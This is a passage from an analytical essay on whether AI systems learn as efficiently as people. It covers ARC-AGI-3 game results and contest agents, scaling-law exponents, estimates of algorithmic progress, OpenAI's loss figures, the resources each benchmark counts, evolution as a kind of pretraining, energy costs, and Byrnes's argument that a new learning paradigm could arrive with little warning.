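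Several features of the comparison favour the model. The testers earned money for finishing games, however many moves they took, and had about 20 minutes for each, so they had little reason to plan at length before acting, though some did restart levels to find shorter solutions. The median is also an easier standard than the original one, and Astra would presumably have beaten the second-best player on fewer levels. However, the median leaves out everyone who failed, which makes it harder to beat. A reduction of half is large enough that these details probably don't reverse the result.

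RHAE doesn't show the full size of the lead. A level reaches the 115% limit when an agent uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and saving more actions doesn't raise the score. Astra's 98.6% in that run therefore looks like a near-tie with the median player. A later model that needed half as many actions as Astra could score at most 100%, only 1.4 points more.

Training on similar games may also have helped Astra, as ARC Prize believes training on similar puzzles helped earlier models. The private games vary more than the puzzles did, so the benefit should be smaller, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

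### One processor, no internet

ARC Prize's Kaggle contest for the games, like the one for the puzzles, allows no internet access. An entry has nine hours on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. It has to play at least 55 games, so each gets less than ten minutes of processor time on average.

Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with an agent called The Duck, which scored 1.21% on the hidden games. The runner-up, Reki, scored 0.87%. In December Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize requires 100%, so it remains unclaimed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* says the prize will carry over to the next contest.

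The Duck ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open language model, in a live Python session. The model played by writing code, and it could view the board as an image or as text, or divide it into regions. When its memory filled up, the software removed the oldest messages. Reki's simpler agent showed a vision-language model pictures of the recent frames and asked for the next one to four actions. It also kept a list of objects that did nothing when clicked, to avoid wasting moves on them. ARC Prize notes that hand-made tools hurt The Duck's performance, and that the third-placed entry did best with most of its extra components turned off.

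Frieder's agent scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final private ranking. It uses the same compressed model as Frieder's puzzle solver. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short batches of actions, and keeps files listing the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The files remain available when the model's context fills up and has to be restarted. The test games don't change the model's weights, so everything it learns during a game is in the text it reads and writes.

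Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, started from the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and scored 16.53% on the hidden games, so the rest of the system made a difference of almost 60 points. Part of that difference came from further training, since Frieder had fine-tuned the compressed model on records of agents at work. Scores on the public games can also be misleading. Sarbloh scored about 60% on them in a single pass, nearly four times its hidden score, though the two figures weight levels differently.

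Banwait blames most failures on perception. In a single trial on only the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when given the board as numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with an image, and 6 when it could also write search code, compared with about 10 for a person. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view, because Claude Opus 4.6 could play some games almost perfectly with the right harness and the same input. Both could be true if weaker models have trouble with some boards and not others.

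Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview contest with StochasticGoose, a small image network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, at a time when language models were doing badly. This agent was closer to a new approach than anything else tried on the benchmark, but it relied on trying very many actions. By June 2026, its developers had switched to a pretrained language model.

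### Fast learning after expensive training

GPT-6 Astra masters unfamiliar games in half as many moves as people, but this does not show that it uses a more efficient learning method. Training it took almost 10²⁷ operations, near the top of the estimates for any model so far. It needs little experience of each game because it has already learned so much in training, which RHAE does not count.

Using the model is expensive too. Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus, so the model cost roughly 20 times as much (and far more if compared with the energy a brain uses). The contest entries show that running costs can fall quickly, since nine hours on one processor presumably cost tens of dollars at most. But Frieder's agent, like the puzzle solver, depends on a model that was expensive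 to pretrain, so its low running cost isn't a sign of a new paradigm.

The rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months is also weak evidence of a break with earlier methods. On the public games, restoring a model's memory of its own reasoning alone tripled its score, and most of the remaining gain came from larger or better-trained models of the same general kind. The scoring also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because it penalizes extra actions more than proportionally. An agent that used five times as many actions as a person and now uses the same number rises from 4% to 100%.

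Today's agents also don't seem to get better at new games by playing others. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro played a stream of ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness that could store what the model learned. On later games, the model was not measurably more efficient with these notes than with the same harness after its memory was erased. A simple store of past solutions helped only when a game was repeated. People may not improve much over nine games in an afternoon either, and ARC Prize's tests weren't designed to measure this. Still, if a system kept getting more efficient as it played new games, that would be harder to explain by pretraining alone.

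ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings. It is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will require genuinely new ideas.

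## Whether small-scale efficiency gains hold at large scale

Researchers have tested most of the data-efficient methods described so far only on small models and little text. Gao's team, for example, trained on 3 billion unique tokens, about a nine-thousandth of the 27 trillion that Nesov guessed for Claude Opus 4. A method that saves data at small scale could save the same share, a larger share, or none at large scale.

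### Better constants and better exponents

A common formula for how loss falls with more data is:

L = E + A ÷ D^b

L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no method can remove because the text itself is unpredictable. A sets how far the loss is above the floor, and b sets how fast that gap closes as the data grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use the values that DeepMind fitted in its Chinchilla study, where E is 1.69, A is 410.7 and b is 0.28. (The full formula has another term for model size, which shrinks towards zero as the model grows.)

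Take that curve as the reference and compare two invented methods with it. One has a better constant, with A divided by 1.9. The other has a better exponent, 0.35 instead of 0.28, but only equals the reference at 100 million tokens. The multipliers in brackets show how many times as much data the reference would need for the same loss:

| Training tokens | Reference | Better constant | Better exponent |
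|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.05 | 2.93 (10) | 4.05 (1) |
| 10 billion | 2.34 | 2.03 (10) | 2.16 (3.2) |
| 1 trillion | 1.87 | 1.78 (10) | 1.78 (10) |
| 100 trillion | 1.74 | 1.72 (10) | 1.71 (32) |

The two multipliers are:

better constant: 1.9^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 10, whatever the amount of data

better exponent: (D ÷ 10⁸)^(0.35 ÷ 0.28 − 1) = (D ÷ 10⁸)^0.25

A team working at BabyLM's scale would keep the method with the better constant and discard the other, even though the other is just as good at 1 trillion tokens and better beyond that. At 1 trillion tokens, a tenfold saving in data lowers loss by only 0.09, so small measurement errors matter a lot.

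Gains can also shrink with scale. If a method had a multiplier of 10 at 100 million tokens but an exponent of 0.21, its advantage would be gone by 1 trillion tokens. Kim's recipes have nearly equal exponents, so they are close to the case where only the constant improves.

A technique may also solve a problem that large runs don't have. Dropout gave Gao's team its biggest gain because it reduces memorisation, which tends to happen when a model reads the same text 120 times. When Gundlach and colleagues tried dropout on a small network with plenty of fresh web text, it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

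### How much past progress depended on scale

Language-model training became an estimated 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an analysis of hundreds of published models. Gundlach and colleagues later ran experiments to try to account for that figure.

The researchers began with ablations on a small transformer, changing components and measuring how much computation the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. These components included the way the network encodes word order, the normalization that keeps its internal signals in range, and the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together suggests that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before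 transformers were introduced in 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even after allowing for better data, better tokenizers and mixtures of experts, the total efficiency gain at this scale was less than a factor of 100.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. With C as the training computation in FLOP, the fitted curves were:

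transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

The LSTM has a better constant than the transformer but a worse exponent. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. A transformer with its older components put back had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so the refinements made since 2017 mostly improved the constant. Replacing the usual optimizer, Adam, with the older SGD also made little difference to the exponent.

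Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide computation between network size and amount of text. Under a rule from 2020, a developer with 100 times as much computation would make the network 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. The Chinchilla study found that both should grow about tenfold. The choice makes little difference at the sizes researchers had tested in 2020, but it matters increasingly at larger sizes.

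Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's division of computation | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

If each doubling of efficiency counts equally, the first two rows account for 88% of the total.

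The total is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiment took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train by the 6-FLOP rule, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 60,000. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have had a better exponent. Nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 rule, either. The finding that scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress is more reliable, since it held throughout the team's sensitivity tests.

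This is bad news for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 expected from better chips over ten years. Small developers could also overlook an architecture as important as the transformer, because it might perform only slightly better than existing ones, or even worse, at the sizes they can afford.

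However, the same experiments suggest that researchers can look for a difference in exponents without much compute. The difference was visible in networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia processor from 2017. Testing a method at a series of small sizes is much more informative than testing it at only one, which can easily mislead.

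### Better data or better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han measured how much of recent progress came from data. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

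Patel and Han suspect that the gain from data would be smaller in large models. Poor text takes up a small network's limited capacity, while a large network can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, though the comparison didn't use the same datasets.

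The figure of 3.7 for models may be too low for the opposite reason. Many architectural changes were meant to keep training from breaking down as networks and clusters of processors grew, and an experiment on small networks doesn't measure that benefit. So a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP could lead to wrong conclusions about both the size of a gain and its cause.

Large developers can check designs at several model sizes before an expensive training run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the "scaling-focused framework" that the company used to make design decisions for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

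Tom Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, replied in November to people who think that dependence on scale greatly inflates estimates of algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI could keep improving its own algorithms quickly without more chips. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of:

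10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the efficiency gain is a factor of 2.5.

Most of the gain remains after correcting for scale, because computation only tripled between the two measurements. Gundlach's comparison spans a decade, so scale can have a much larger effect. Outsiders can't work out the true correction from Davidson's numbers. They would need companies to publish results from scaled-down models.

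### Loss in the largest models

OpenAI published its loss figures at full scale in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In that post, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that other methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict, and to base shared safety standards partly on the results.

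The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss used throughout these sections. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by averaging the surprisal of every correct token, using natural logarithms. A summary of Pachocki's post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives the following approximate losses, to which the table adds the equivalent average probability:

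| Model or stage | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Code is easier to predict than ordinary writing, so these losses aren't comparable with the 3 to 4 that fixed-data experiments reached on web text.

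Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. The acceleration is surprising because curves like those above flatten out. If computation grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last.

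Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss averages 0.90 per token, or 900 in total. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model's loss averages 1.00. Failing to correct for this would hide progress around 2024, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI says its sample of unseen code is small.

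A real acceleration could also have an ordinary explanation. OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power that had become available in the meantime. The timing fits: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, the recent steep fall in loss is partly catch-up. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year, well below the recent rate of 0.156.

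### More computation, better data or better learning

These figures don't show whether the improvement comes from better data efficiency, more computation or better data. OpenAI plotted loss against date, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP.

A rough calculation shows how much is missing. In the Chinchilla formula, the computation needed to reach a loss L is proportional to 1 ÷ (L − E)^6.5. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 with an unchanged method would therefore multiply the computation by:

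[(0.91 − E) ÷ (0.76 − E)]^6.5

Outsiders don't know the floor for OpenAI's code. The fall takes about 6 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, about 19 times if it is 0.5, and about 270 times if it is 0.65. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. If OpenAI's pretraining followed that trend, the added compute could account for the whole fall with either of the two lower floors. With the highest, the method would also have to be about twice as efficient. The exponent of 6.5 comes from web text and may be wrong for code, which widens the range further.

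Better data could lower the loss even if the model got no better at learning from a given amount of text. Raschka mentions, for example, that developers adjust the share of code in the training text. More code would probably improve predictions of OpenAI's code in particular.

Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. But the loss depends on the tokenizer and the test text, so outsiders can't directly compare the two companies' figures.

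### Progress outside pretraining

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models that have the same pretraining loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose an estimated 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other data, but it may not hold for the leading closed models.

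Loss also sometimes improves faster than measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that the capability indices don't show the sharp break of early 2026. To explain this gap, researchers at METR hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those in longer reasoning.

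### Comparing a new method with today's models

Today's approach has become more efficient, even if OpenAI's loss figures can't show by how much. If the two gains that Patel and Han measured simply multiply, public training methods became about 44 times as compute-efficient between 2019 and 2025 at 10¹⁹ FLOP:

12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44

A new method 44 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe, which was essentially GPT-2 and its web text, would only match what anyone could download in 2025. The leading companies are presumably further ahead.

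An old reference can also make a method seem to improve when it doesn't. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more computation each year. Their efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. The apparent growth comes entirely from the LSTM's poor scaling exponent.

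A rival to today's paradigm should be compared with a current, well-tuned version of it. BabyLM's GPT-2 baseline and Slowrun's one-pass Nanochat are too weak, and so are the early-2025 commercial models that small puzzle networks once outscored on ARC. The baseline also has to be updated as the field improves. If today's approach became three times as efficient every year, it would take about two years to catch up with a rival that started out ten times as efficient but did not improve.

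Comparing only current performance would put a new method at a disadvantage, though, because thousands of people have spent years tuning transformers. A new method could easily perform worse than transformers at every size researchers can afford to test and still have a better scaling exponent. Researchers could see this in its steeper loss curve before it outperformed transformers at any size.

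## What the tests count and what they leave out

A comparison between a new method and today's models also depends on which resources the test counts. Every benchmark covered so far controls some resources but not others, so a developer can make a system look efficient by using large amounts of the ones that aren't counted.

### What each test controls

| Test | Training data | Training computation | Computation in use | Actions | Prior knowledge | Breadth of tasks |
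|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | limits | no limit, but entrants reported it in 2025 | no | – | random starting weights, but allows teachers | language |
| Slowrun | limits | limits, by running time | no stated limit | – | random starting weights | predicting web text |
| Head-camera challenge | limits | no stated limit | no stated limit | – | bans pretrained parts | words and grammar, with images |
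| ARC puzzles, leaderboard | no | no | reports, as cost | – | no limit on what a system knows | grid puzzles |
| ARC puzzles, contest | no | no | limits | – | no limit on what a system knows | grid puzzles |
| ARC games, leaderboard | no | no | reports, as cost | scores | excludes harnesses built for the games | grid games |
| ARC games, contest | no | no | limits | scores | no limit on what a system knows | grid games |

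No single test in the table covers everything. The first three restrict what a model learns from but not what it costs to run. The ARC tests limit or publish the running cost, and the games also count moves, but developers can train their models on anything beforehand. Each of the seven tests covers only one kind of task.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system might save. It reduces them all to a count of actions, a decision it calls "opinionated". This makes people and machines easy to compare, but time and computation hardly affect the count.

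Training computation gets the least attention. BabyLM's organisers decided not to cap it for 2026, partly because FLOP are technically harder to count than words, as *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* explains. The 2025 organisers asked entrants to report the FLOP used in development and in the final training run, as Charpentier and colleagues describe.

The size of a network is a poor substitute. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, not counting its puzzle identifiers, but training it took four H100s more than 48 hours, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the upper limit for 48 hours is:

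4 × (172,800 seconds) × (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is roughly 700 times the limit for Vakde's 67-cent transformer, which scored about the same on ARC-AGI-1.

A test that covered every column would combine the existing rules. A model would start from random weights and learn from only as much text, video and play as a child gets. Its developers would report the total FLOP, including the compute used by any teacher models and trial runs. The trained model would run on fixed hardware, as in the ARC contests, and take hidden tests of language, vision and puzzles, plus private games that count its moves. The same model would have to take every test and play every game, so that developers couldn't enter a specialist model for each one.

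A human-scale learning benchmark should report training computation rather than cap it tightly. A child's brain has about a thousand times as much computation available per word as a large training run uses, so a low cap could exclude methods that learn as children do.

### Evolution as pretraining

Every count of the words a child hears starts at birth. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues that this leaves out most of the data behind an animal's abilities. Spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours, far too soon to have learned how. Deer mouse pups raised by another species of deer mouse still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

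In Zador's account, evolution is a slow form of reinforcement learning in which the number of offspring is the reward and the genome stores the results. Learning during a lifetime is a second, faster process inside the first. Evolution has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, while an artificial network that starts from random weights has to do the work of both in one training run. Zador suggests that this training could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately as "supervised learning".

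If so, the human counterpart of pretraining is evolution plus childhood, and comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's trillions leaves out evolution, the larger part of the human total.

The argument works better for walking than for language or puzzles. Zador acknowledges that people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Our distant ancestors also didn't read text or play video games, so evolution can have helped with these skills only indirectly. In Zador's example, people seem to be born with circuits for recognising faces but have to learn each particular face. The brain's language areas may give children a similar head start with grammar and vocabulary.

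The main reply is that the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained network. Zador's paper supplies the numbers. A nucleotide is one of four chemical letters, so it carries 2 bits, and picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits:

genome: (3 × 10⁹ nucleotides) × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

wiring: (10¹¹ neurons) × (10³ connections each) × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

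wiring ÷ genome ≈ 600,000

Even if the genome did nothing but list the brain's connections, it could list only about one in 600,000. Zador rounds this gap up to at least six orders of magnitude. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), a later paper from his laboratory, puts it at five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone.

Frieder's puzzle-solving model takes up 66 gigabytes after heavy compression, almost 90 times the genome's capacity of 0.75 gigabytes. That capacity would hold about 125 million words of plain English text, not much more than BabyLM's larger corpus. Evolution therefore can't have given children a store of facts like the one a language model gets from trillions of words.

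The genome could have given humans a very good way of learning, because it holds rules for wiring a brain, and short rules can specify a lot. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. A short rule can also greatly reduce the data a learner needs. If a learner already knows that an object stays the same when it moves, what it learns about an object on one square of the largest ARC grid applies to all 900. A learner without that rule might need examples from many squares.

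A larger human genome was presumably possible, since the lungfish genome is more than 40 times as large. Zador thinks the human genome's small capacity may be useful, because only general rules fit in it. In ordinary transfer learning, by contrast, developers reuse most or all of a trained network's connections, including those specific to the old task.

The reply puts a limit on how much information evolution passes on, but not on how much experience it took to find that information. A newborn's genetic inheritance fits into less than a gigabyte, so a method as data-efficient as a child shouldn't need a huge store of built-in knowledge. But evolution's search for that information was enormous, and researchers might need a long search too.

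### Adult players and blank networks

The people in ARC's human tests had also been learning for decades. For the games, ARC Prize published results from 458 members of the public with varied ages, jobs and levels of education. At 5,000 waking hours a year, a 30-year-old has been awake for about 150,000 hours. The median attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, so a player that age started with over a million times as much experience as the game provided.

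Some of the players' prior experience must have helped, even though the designers excluded letters and familiar symbols. Many players would have used arrow keys before, and would have known that games have levels and that energy can run out. Chollet and colleagues argue that human reasoning, unlike that of AI systems, doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject. The human results can't establish this about people, because all the players had general knowledge.

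ARC-AGI-3 thus compares two experienced learners, without measuring which of them learned more efficiently beforehand.

BabyLM's models start with random weights rather than a brain shaped by evolution, and the human scores on its grammar test come from adults. A model that falls short of those scores may have a worse learning method than a child, or it may only lack what a child is born with.

Testing children of several ages on the same private games would help separate these influences. If five-year-olds needed only slightly more moves than adults, decades of experience would explain little of the human result.

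### The price of 20 watts

ARC Prize also compared the running costs of Astra and a human brain. It assumed that a brain uses 20 watts and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A session lasted 90 minutes, and people attempted about nine games in it:

0.020 kilowatts × 1.5 hours × $0.20 = $0.006 per session

$0.006 ÷ 9 ≈ $0.00067 per game, or about 0.07 cents

Astra cost about $340 per game, roughly 500,000 times as much. But this compares a retail price with the cost of electricity alone. Astra's price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit, and outsiders don't know how much of it goes to electricity. If a tenth did, the ratio would drop to about 50,000.

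The human figure is also too low, though none of the corrections comes close to closing the gap. The brain depends on a body that uses about five times as much energy in total, and food costs more than electricity. ARC Prize also divided the cost by the number of games people attempted, but people finished only 42% of their attempts on the public games. At that rate, the cost per finished game would be about 0.16 cents.

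The comparison also leaves out training on both sides. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours by age 30, or $1,050 of electricity at the same price. Astra's training took almost 10²⁷ operations. If its chips did 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, about what an H100 manages in practice, training used around 560 million kilowatt-hours, worth $110 million. That is 100,000 times as much as the person used. (OpenAI can run any number of copies after training once, though, while every person has to grow up separately.)

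Much of this difference comes from hardware. Carlsmith's central estimate is that a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts. That is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 100 times as many as the chips in this example. The remaining factor of 1,000 is the difference in total computation. Better chips could therefore greatly shrink the energy gap without any change in how models learn.

### Teachers and artificial data

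By learning from a teacher model, a model can benefit from far more text than it reads. BabyLM's word limit includes the teacher's training text only if entrants train their model to match the teacher's probabilities, not if they train it on text the teacher wrote.

*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that used this difference and ranked first in the multilingual track at submission. Edman and Fraser had Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba model pretrained on trillions of tokens, shorten BabyLM's English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Shortening cut the text to less than a third of its length, so they could fit the content of three times as much text under the same word limit.

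The final model beat the official baseline by 11.3 points on the public tests. The entrants' own experiments suggest that the teacher was responsible for only a small part of this:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original examples | 39.5 |
| Short examples joined into passages of 512 words | 45.8 |
| The same passages, shortened and translated by the teacher | 48.5 |

Joining the examples needs no teacher, and it improved the score more than twice as much as the teacher's rewriting did. A larger network and a vocabulary of single characters raised the score further, to 50.2. Edman and Fraser also cite two earlier BabyLM teams whose artificial bedtime stories and child-directed speech lowered their scores.

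Ignoring a teacher's training overstates the student's efficiency, but counting all of that training as the student's would understate it. The teacher's knowledge reaches the student only through the text the teacher writes, much as evolution's results reach a child through the genome. Reporting results with and without the teacher, as this table does, is more informative than either way of counting.

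Artificial data can also hide computation. NVIDIA explains that long reasoning by large models wouldn't fit into the time limit of the 2025 ARC contest. The winning team, NVARC, had large models do the reasoning in advance to create practice puzzles, then trained a smaller model on the results. During the contest, the smaller model mainly had to recognise and adapt patterns. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) puts that model's training set at 3.26 million samples, including altered copies. The contest's figure of $0.20 per puzzle excludes all of this earlier work.

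*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further by having a model repeatedly write new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the model may have seen a puzzle so similar to each test puzzle that it hardly needs to learn anything new.

### Tuning on the test

Researchers also learn from test scores and build what they learn into their next system. ARC-AGI-1's original private set had only 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize and earlier organisers used it in four contests. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on that set, each of which could reveal a little about the hidden puzzles.

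Luck alone can raise the best score considerably. Suppose 1,000 entries can each solve half of all such puzzles. On a test of 100 puzzles, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and if the entries' errors are independent, the best entry will score about 66%. Real entries resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller.

Learning which methods suit the hidden puzzles could raise a score even more. In 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private set, but all the teams' entries together solved 49%. Someone who knew which program worked on which puzzle could have more than doubled the record by combining existing programs.

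BabyLM's organisers guard against tuning on the public tests by adding hidden ones, which they released two weeks before the deadline in 2025. Edman and Fraser's results show why hidden tests are useful. Their lead over the baseline fell from 11.3 points on the public tests to 6.5 when the average included the hidden ones. Tuning on the public tests would produce a drop like this, though the hidden tests may just have suited the baseline better.

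The limit on repeated text doesn't apply to trial runs. A team that trained 200 trial models on a billion words each, counting repeats, would process 200 billion words before its final run. Little of that text would influence the final model, because the team would carry over only its choice of settings. But if the models were the same size, the trials would take 200 times as much computation as the final run, and well-funded teams can afford more computation.

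### Altered copies as hints

Small ARC networks train on recoloured, rotated and flipped copies of each puzzle. If black stays fixed, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, and a grid can be rotated or flipped into eight orientations. One puzzle therefore has about 2.9 million possible versions.

The copies contain no new human-made puzzles, but the programmer uses them to teach the network that particular colours and directions have no fixed meaning. That is true of most ARC puzzles and false of many other things. The mirror image of the letter b is a d, so a network that learned to read from flipped copies would learn to confuse the two.

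The same hint also helps during the test. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined the trained network that ARC Prize had used to verify the Tiny Recursive Model's scores. The network solved 29.25% of the public evaluation puzzles when it answered each one once, and 40.00% when it answered 1,000 altered versions of each and its most common answer was counted. More than a quarter of the higher score therefore depended on the vote. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, by contrast, ARC Prize found that altered copies mattered much more in training than in the final vote.

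An adult solver also knows, without being shown 1,000 copies of a puzzle, that turning it upside down rarely changes the idea behind it. A network that worked this out from the original puzzles would be learning something that programmers now provide.

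## Which results would be early signs of a new paradigm

Even a test that counted every resource could miss a new paradigm if the method looked unimpressive until shortly before it became generally capable. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) expects something close to this. If he is right, the usual approach of waiting for a high score would give almost no warning.

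### The case for little warning

Byrnes believes that human intelligence comes mainly from one learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks it starts out more or less random and learns whatever it needs. People have used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, which their ancestors on the savannah didn't need. The design also has to fit into a small genome. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning exists, and that language models don't have it. Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories about the cortex but have built only toy simulations.

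Byrnes also thinks the method would need very little computation. The guess is that one gaming graphics card could run an AI with human ability at human speed, and could even train it from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Chinchilla, a large model of that year, had 70 billion parameters, so a thousandth of its training computation is:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (1.4 × 10¹² tokens) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

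At the price Vakde paid to rent a gaming card, that much computation costs about $400 if the card runs at full speed. Byrnes's guess is extreme, at a seventeenth of the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range for a person's first 30 years. But Q Labs' record Slowrun entry already used more computation than Byrnes's guess. If Byrnes is right, small groups have enough computing power and lack only the algorithm.

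Byrnes's most important claim for benchmarks is that a brain-like system would become useful later in its development than language models did. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which contains the results of human thought. A brain-like system would have to build up its abilities by itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes likewise expects that anything preventing a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent (much better than people at working things out in nearly every field) would also have prevented it from doing useful intellectual work at all.

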